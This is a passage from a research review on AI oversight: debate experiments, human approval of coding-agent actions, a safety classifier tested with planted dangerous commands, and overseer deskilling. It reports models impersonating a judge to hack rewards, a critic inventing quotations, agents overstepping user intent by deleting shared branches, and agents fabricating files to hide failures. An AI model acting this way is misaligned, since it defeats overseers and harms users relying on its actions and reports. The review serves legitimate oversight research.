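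The main comparison was with open consultancy, where the model defends its own answer with no critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the false approval rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. Reducing false approvals is valuable for training because each one rewards the policy for a mistake.

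A one-sided defence makes judges more willing to approve an answer, so these gains are not gains over seeing the answer alone. Whether a critic improves on the answer alone depends on how well the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones. In the three successful pairs, the critic did this better than the unaided judge, and judges who read its critique scored within three points of the critic itself. In the other two pairs, the critic did no better than the unaided judge.

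The judges in those two pairs also checked less themselves when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, before using debate to label data. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

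Later rounds of argument made little difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who read the full debate on 94–99% of verdicts. For labelling, the useful part of debate may therefore be little more than an independent critique.

### Training against a critic

Better labels don't guarantee a better policy, because training may expose weaknesses in the judge that a single round of labelling doesn't. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned the remaining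 share. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to its peak. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

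The stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. However, the debate version used a learning rate four times lower, so slower learning may explain part of the delay before the model fooled the judge.

The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs it won on almost every problem by writing at great length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. It learned to quibble over wording and rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. A word limit works, but it also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error at length.

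With an even weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic improved the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than in labelling. Neither study used human judges, so the results apply to people only by analogy.

### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

Debate is meant for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, so ideally it should work even when the capability gap is large. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested this in four games, one of them a debate. The study measured capability in Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead normally wins about 91% of games. At a fixed gap, debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

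The study concerned nested oversight, in which people supervise a slightly stronger system, that system supervises a stronger one, and so on. Smaller steps make each stage more reliable but require more stages. For example, if failures are independent, five stages that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed 77% of the time, while two stages that each succeed 80% of the time will both succeed only 64% of the time. If the stages share a weakness, a deception that works at one may also work at the others.

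### How a dishonest debater could win

Experiments may overstate how hard it is to lie in a debate. Michael and colleagues note that GPT-4 may have lied badly because its training encouraged honesty, and that their human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would have worked. Debaters can also lie when they refute an opponent. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and easily swayed the judge.

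A lone adviser can win by withholding evidence. In the human consultancies, 52% of judges' mistakes happened partly because the judge couldn't get the crucial passage out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage if they find it. In 46% of mistaken verdicts after debates, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence. These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each condition.

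More capable debaters should overlook less, but they may also be able to construct an argument with hundreds of plausible steps and an error that nobody can find in a reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In the example with 1,024 numbers, the equivalent would be that the opponent knows the total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the mistake.

The judge's existing beliefs are another obstacle. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had no opinion about the invented stories, and nearly all began close to 50–50. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead tested claims about COVID-19 on judges with mainstream or sceptical views. Across 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy, debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy in both groups, though it helped mainstream judges more. Among mainstream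 judges who remained wrong, confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate.

In Carro and colleagues' study, most judges who began with a mistaken belief still chose the wrong statement after a debate. These 45 judges held a false general belief about the topic, such as that no reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%.

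### What the proofs assume about people

Formal work addresses some of these problems. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. In 2025, they proposed prover-estimator debate, a version intended to reduce the danger from obfuscated arguments.

The guarantees assume that the human judge is right. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) explains that formal analyses of debate treat a task as a computation that occasionally uses a person's judgment, which they define as correct. The proofs can therefore limit how many judgments people have to make, but they don't protect against wrong ones. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win,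 and that juries of people with different biases might reduce the risk.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc allow for human error, though in a simpler setting where a person questions one AI system instead of judging a debate. The person accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks. For example, a standard randomised test detects a wrong matrix multiplication at least half the time, so if the person makes no mistakes, a wrong answer passes five such tests at most about 3% of the time. But if the person carries out each test correctly 97% of the time, a correct answer passes all five only about 86% of the time. More checks catch more false claims but also give the person more chances to reject a true one.

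This guarantee requires a known limit on how often a false claim can pass each check, whatever the AI system answers. Randomised tests can provide that limit for matrix multiplication, but nobody has a comparable one for a person weighing two arguments about history or policy. An error rate measured on ordinary arguments also may not hold after training. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, reviewers approved wrong answers much more often after the model had been rewarded for winning approval.

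## How people perform when approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent answers a stream of short requests for permission, often while busy with something else, whereas a debate judge has one question to settle and can usually take a few minutes over it. Most of the evidence about supervising agents concerns coding agents, which edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. Some of their actions, such as deleting a database or reading a file of passwords, leave no trace in the finished program.

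### What a permission request leaves out

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Reviewers often can't tell whether a command is safe from its text alone. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". This command runs whatever steps the project's build file specifies, so it can be harmless in one project and destructive in another.

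The reviewer also has to know what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. To judge these actions, a reviewer needs to know what would be deleted, who owns it and whether anyone could restore it.

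Many people look at only part of a request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and respondents could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (77%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is sensible if the request makes those effects obvious.

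Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions more carefully than other developers do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at the requests they still had to approve. These results are all self-reported, and people may read less than they realize.

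### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people review an agent's requests carefully. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a person who never reads them approves 100%. Users who reject 3% may be rejecting many harmless requests, for instance because the agent has misunderstood the task. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervene because an agent has misunderstood them or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it is about to run a risky command.

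The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad actions. The mix of users answering requests was changing too, because many had found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. A plan gives users more to disagree with, such as the choice of method, so a higher rejection rate doesn't mean that people are better at noticing danger in plans.

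### A test with known dangerous commands

To measure the false approval rate, researchers need requests they know are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own code. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

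The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), which makes their false approval rate 86%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which an AI classifier, instead of the user, allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table combines the two results, using Anthropic's counts of the cases where the testers and the classifier disagreed.

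| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers were least useful where a second check was needed, because they caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. People who click without reading get through more requests, so they may make up more of the later group. Fatigue can't be the main problem in this test, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start.

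People probably do better in their own projects, where a mistake would have consequences for them, than they did in this test. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled environment, and a tester could reasonably assume that nothing in a paid study would cause real damage. But knowing they were being evaluated should have made testers more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, and it doesn't list the dangerous ones, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

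Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Modest design flaws could not explain a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%, but other researchers should repeat the test with commands they publish and with people working on their own code.

The classifier did worse on harder cases. In its earlier engineering post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

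Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its test results, but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their mode. If they keep manual approval for their riskiest work, a gap like this would appear even if they reviewed well.

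### Everyday tasks described in plain language

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independently funded experiment with a much easier approval task. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

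People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that the user hadn't requested. Several features of the experiment could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Each approval request described the action's consequences in ordinary language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Unrequested actions made up 39% of the 18 approval requests, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. Participants had also just answered questions about whether they would want an assistant to do such things, and 18 requests are too few to cause much fatigue.

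The two results also measure different things, because some of Yan's unrequested actions were mild. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed a phone call to confirm a flight. Their blocking rate was 68% excluding that call. About a third of them still let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

### Reviewing the code that agents write

People can also check an agent's work after the agent has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks that came with the task. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

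Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). Better Python programmers fixed more defects, but people with more experience using agents did not. Managers therefore can't treat a reviewer's confidence or familiarity with the tools as a reliable sign that the code is sound.

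He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. They examined 196,212 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

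| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

This study is some of the best evidence that human review is shrinking, because it tracks one company over time. It doesn't show that individual reviewers became less accurate. Review declined partly because, late in the period, the company began letting an AI review and approve some changes. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments after the researchers adjusted for size.

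The share of pull requests that developers merged into the program changed little, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because it records the reviewers' own decisions, so it would stay high if they started to approve everything. Reverts are more informative because they happen after approval, and a sudden large increase in broken code would probably have raised them.

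But a revert requires someone to notice a problem soon and decide to undo the change. An undiscovered security hole produces no revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. If fewer people read the code, they may find fewer of its defects. And when the number of changes triples, a constant revert rate means three times as many reverts.

The rates could also have stayed flat because AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because the lost human reviews had never caught much. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. To learn more, the company could ask experts to examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after.

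Open-source projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories of AI software. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, a similar rate to early 2024. The median gap in review rates between these and AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% in a constant set of active repositories. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review, and that those from developers with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than those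 from core members.

### What the law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of the risk of automation bias. After a postponement, these duties begin to apply in December 2027. They cover uses such as hiring, credit decisions and policing, so they usually don't apply to an ordinary coding agent. But the people who oversee high-risk systems may face the same difficulties as those who approve a coding agent's actions.

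Wu and colleagues' survey gives no sign that knowing about the risks of AI agents makes developers review agents' actions more carefully. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Even so, the survey can't show that knowing about problems makes people less careful.

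Article 14 sets no maximum false approval rate. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an essay on similar rules in American states, Spatola (2026) warns that lawmakers may assume that a person who is present is exercising judgment. He suggests testing whether users can still detect an AI system's failures after repeated exposure to it. Anthropic's swapped requests are one way to run such a test.

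### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One remedy is to show reviewers what an action would do. *Shall We Approve?* tested this with AI approvers. Those that judged a command by its text blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Giving approvers a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not the number of unnecessary blocks, while giving them observed effects reduced both. People would presumably benefit from the same information, but that would have to be tested separately. Anthropic already gives its classifier some of this information by showing it the current state of the files before a command that could discard a programmer's uncommitted work. A permission request could show a person the same thing.

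Another common proposal is to ask less often, so that each request gets more attention. Yan compared approval of every action with two ways of reducing requests. In one, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. In the other, users set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
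|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model screens first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Neither alternative improved protection. The AI model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, so these actions made up 70% of the requests instead of 39%, but people blocked no more of them. Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" 81% of the time and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan recruited some extra people for this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

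Yan's experiment was too short to test whether asking less often prevents approval fatigue, which is the main argument for doing so. It does show that a shorter list isn't enough by itself. A system that cuts the number of requests by learning from past approvals could make things worse because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference.

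The evidence for reviewing plans is more limited. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but Anthropic didn't test whether they notice a dangerous step in one. A plan also can't show every command the agent will later choose. "Clean up old branches" would look reasonable in a plan, but the danger appears only when the agent decides which branches to delete.

Automated screening has the strongest results, though most of them come from the company that sells it. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic dangerous actions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Those tests had no human reviewers for comparison.

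Screening actions with a classifier can stop more harmful ones than a careless reviewer would, but fewer than a careful one. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful. With the error rates in Anthropic's engineering post, the classifier would stop 83 of them and wrongly block about 400 safe actions. A person who then reviewed only the blocked actions would see 483 requests, about one in six of them harmful, and might find it easier to stay alert. But the other 17 harmful actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them. A person who reviewed all 100,000 actions would let 86 harmful ones through if they did as well as Anthropic's testers, and ten if they caught 90%.

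Employers can find out which kind of reviewer they have by planting harmless test cases among real requests, as Anthropic did. It is less clear whether planted cases keep people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, and across the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Feedback may help more than planted cases. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, although practice could also explain the gain.

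Planted cases also have to be frequent enough to measure false approval rates. A company that gave one planted case to each of 100 employees could estimate the group's rate to within about ten percentage points, but would learn almost nothing about any individual employee.

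## Whether supervising AI weakens attention and skill

People who supervise AI for months or years might get worse at it, even if the AI stays the same. Planted test cases can measure how well people supervise AI today, but they don't show this long-term effect. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the same problem about industrial plants where computers had taken over processes that people once controlled by hand. Those people still had to watch the computer and take over when something went wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

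Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Skills decay when people don't use them, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an alarm may have to act before they can do that.

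Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The operators of 1983 had often learned the process by controlling it, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. Programmers who learned to code before AI agents existed may now be in a similar position to those operators. Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. This makes review weak even if nobody loses any skill, but it doesn't cause review to get worse over time.

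Bainbridge drew on earlier research and ran no new experiment. Controlling an industrial process is also quite different from reading code, so her argument needs testing on people who supervise AI.

### Attention, trust and skill

A reviewer could get worse in several ways. Their attention can lapse during a task, though rest should restore it. Over many tasks, they can come to trust the AI too much after a run of good results and check less, though seeing the AI fail should reduce that trust. They can also lose skill, which takes longer and persists even when they are rested and suspicious of the AI.

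Each effect requires different evidence. Researchers can measure lapses of attention by planting errors at random points in a session. They can measure over-trust by giving people AI systems with different track records and seeing who checks less. To measure loss of skill, they need to test people without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who didn't use it.

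### Doctors whose AI assistant got worse

A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether physicians notice when an AI system deteriorates. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

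The physicians did not simply copy the AI. Copying would have scored 90% at the start and zero at the end. They scored below 90% at the start, so they must have overruled some correct advice. Neely doesn't give their accuracy without AI, which would show how much the bad advice lowered it. In the last stage, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which may have made the sounds harder to classify regardless of the AI's advice.

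The results can't separate over-trust from tiredness, because the AI got worse as the session went on. Adding a group that used the unreliable version first would help show whether the AI's early success made physicians less careful later. Neely also notes that 38% of the participants were still in training, that the study covered a single diagnostic skill, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. A slower decline would probably be even harder to notice.

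Automation bias on this scale long predates current AI systems. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect computer advice on mammograms in 33–48% of cases. The physicians judging heart sounds were wrong about 42% of the time in the final stage, but the tasks are too different to show a trend.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

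The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Once the centres had AI, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

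| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so the additional growths that doctors missed seem to have been the less dangerous ones.

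The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall in detection. The number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas. Detection with AI switched on was also below the earlier rate, though that difference could be due to chance. This could mean that the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, or that something else lowered detection in every examination.

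Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment that fits this explanation, in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI was also looking for growths. Doctors used to waiting for the AI's markers may search less thoroughly when the AI is off, even if they can still recognise an adenoma. Such a habit would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients would face the same risk until it was reversed.

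van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, describe the change as "skill reallocation". Doctors practise less at what the AI does reliably and may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues said that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

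### Studies that found no loss

A longer Japanese study found no such decline. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. The study matched similar patients but did not assign them at random.

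A letter criticizing the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But patients were not randomly assigned, so the groups may also have differed in how many had cancer. The objection is also about how doctors perform with AI, not whether they lose the skill to work without it.

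The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The colonoscopy results therefore justify measuring doctors' performance without AI, but they don't show that AI generally makes doctors lose skill.

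Evidence from other occupations is also indirect. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study as evidence that heavy automation weakens pilots' manual flying skills, which is close to Bainbridge's original concern. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, better Python programmers fixed more hidden defects, so losing programming skill would probably make people worse at reviewing an agent's code. But the experiment compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether using agents changed anyone's skill.

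### The proposed feedback loop

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage could spread through training. They describe a potential feedback loop in which tired or detached users approve an agent's work without much thought, and developers treat the approvals as evidence of success. Training then favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which encourage the next users to check even less. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this loop than for others.

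Rejections dropped during sessions of Anthropic's test with planted commands, which is some evidence that attention falls. But none of the studies described here retested the same supervisors of AI agents after months of work. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. This is weak evidence that they lost skill, because brain activity during a task doesn't show what someone can do afterwards.

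Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising a series of actions is much harder than judging a search result, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The Japanese colonoscopy study gives the objection some support, since doctors used AI for three years with no apparent loss of skill. But their AI did one narrow job, and the doctors still carried out every examination themselves.

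Anthropic and OpenAI both collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users and can use it in training, but their disclosures don't establish that either company rewards a model when a user approves an agent's action. Ratings are voluntary, and someone who approves an agent's requests without reading them may never rate anything. Thumbs data could therefore contain fewer inattentive judgments than a log of approvals would.

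### When inattentive approvals would mislead training

If developers did train on approvals, the effect would depend on what users do when they aren't reading carefully. A user who approves everything weakens the training signal, as random errors do, but doesn't favour bad actions. The loop occurs only if inattentive users prefer some outputs to others, for example because a short, confident summary looks safe at a glance.

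As an invented illustration, suppose a user reads a share $a$ of requests carefully and always judges those correctly. The user skims the rest, approving 98% of those with a smooth summary and 88% of those with a long, awkward one. The approval rates for a correct action with an awkward summary and a faulty action with a smooth one are then

$$P_{\text{correct}} = a + 0.88\,(1-a), \qquad P_{\text{faulty}} = 0.98\,(1-a)$$

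| Requests read carefully | Correct action, awkward summary | Faulty action, smooth summary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 49% |
| 20% | 90% | 78% |
| 5% | 89% | 93% |

The faulty action gets more approval only when the user reads fewer than about 9% of requests. If skimming users preferred smooth summaries by 30 points instead of 10, this threshold would rise to about 23%. Attention this low is plausible, because people in Anthropic's test rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests.

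Smooth summaries have an advantage even above the threshold. If the user skims some requests, a faulty action with a smooth summary gets more approval than an equally faulty action with a rougher one, and the gap widens as the user pays less attention. Training could therefore make faults harder to notice long before it makes them more common. It could also teach the agent to describe correct actions more clearly, which would be an improvement.

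Wen and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that training on weak judgments can make outputs harder to review. However, its approval measures simulated reviewers short of time or information, not reviewers whose judgment had declined through using AI. The experiment also covered only one round of training. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files, but that research doesn't show that careless approvals taught them to do this.

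The last part of the loop is an inference that a model that is harder to review makes people even less attentive, which produces worse data for its successor. This would be difficult to confirm from ordinary use, because more capable models may be harder to review for other reasons. A developer could test part of it by training one copy of a model on approvals from the start of users' sessions and another on approvals from the end. If rested reviewers then missed more errors from the second copy, that would be direct evidence that fatigue had affected training.

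Mitchell and colleagues say that developers' growing use of AI feedback makes human feedback less reliable as a way to correct models. But it also means that fewer careless human approvals enter training directly. An AI grader trained on such approvals could still pass on their bias.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, some to keep people alert and others to preserve their skills. One is to have reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. A version of this didn't improve performance in the heart-sound study. In the final stage, physicians who formed a view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study included only 48 physicians, so the method may not be harmful, but the result gives no reason to rely on it. Mitchell and colleagues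 also cite evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

To preserve skill, some researchers recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI off and to record doctors' performance with and without it separately. The reasoning is sound, but in the Polish study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell after AI was introduced even though they still performed about 47% of examinations without it. Either the fall was not a loss of skill, or ordinary work without AI wasn't enough to prevent one. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better.

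Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss too many. Neely recommends similar tests for any company that relies on human oversight. Planted errors measure attention well, but Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to a computer to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Less trust may be appropriate for an agent that often makes mistakes, but if the agent is reliable, frequent planted errors would waste reviewers' time and might lead them to reject good work.

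Employers could also watch for shorter review times or fewer disagreements with the AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure, for instance by leaving a request open without reading it. Fewer disagreements, like a high approval rate, can also mean the AI has improved.

The research on watching displays that Bainbridge cites supports breaks and shorter shifts, but it is uncertain how well they work for people approving agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues would also reward careful review and remove productivity targets that discourage it. Rewards may not be enough on their own, since bonuses for correct answers did not prevent confirmation bias in Recchia and colleagues' experiment.

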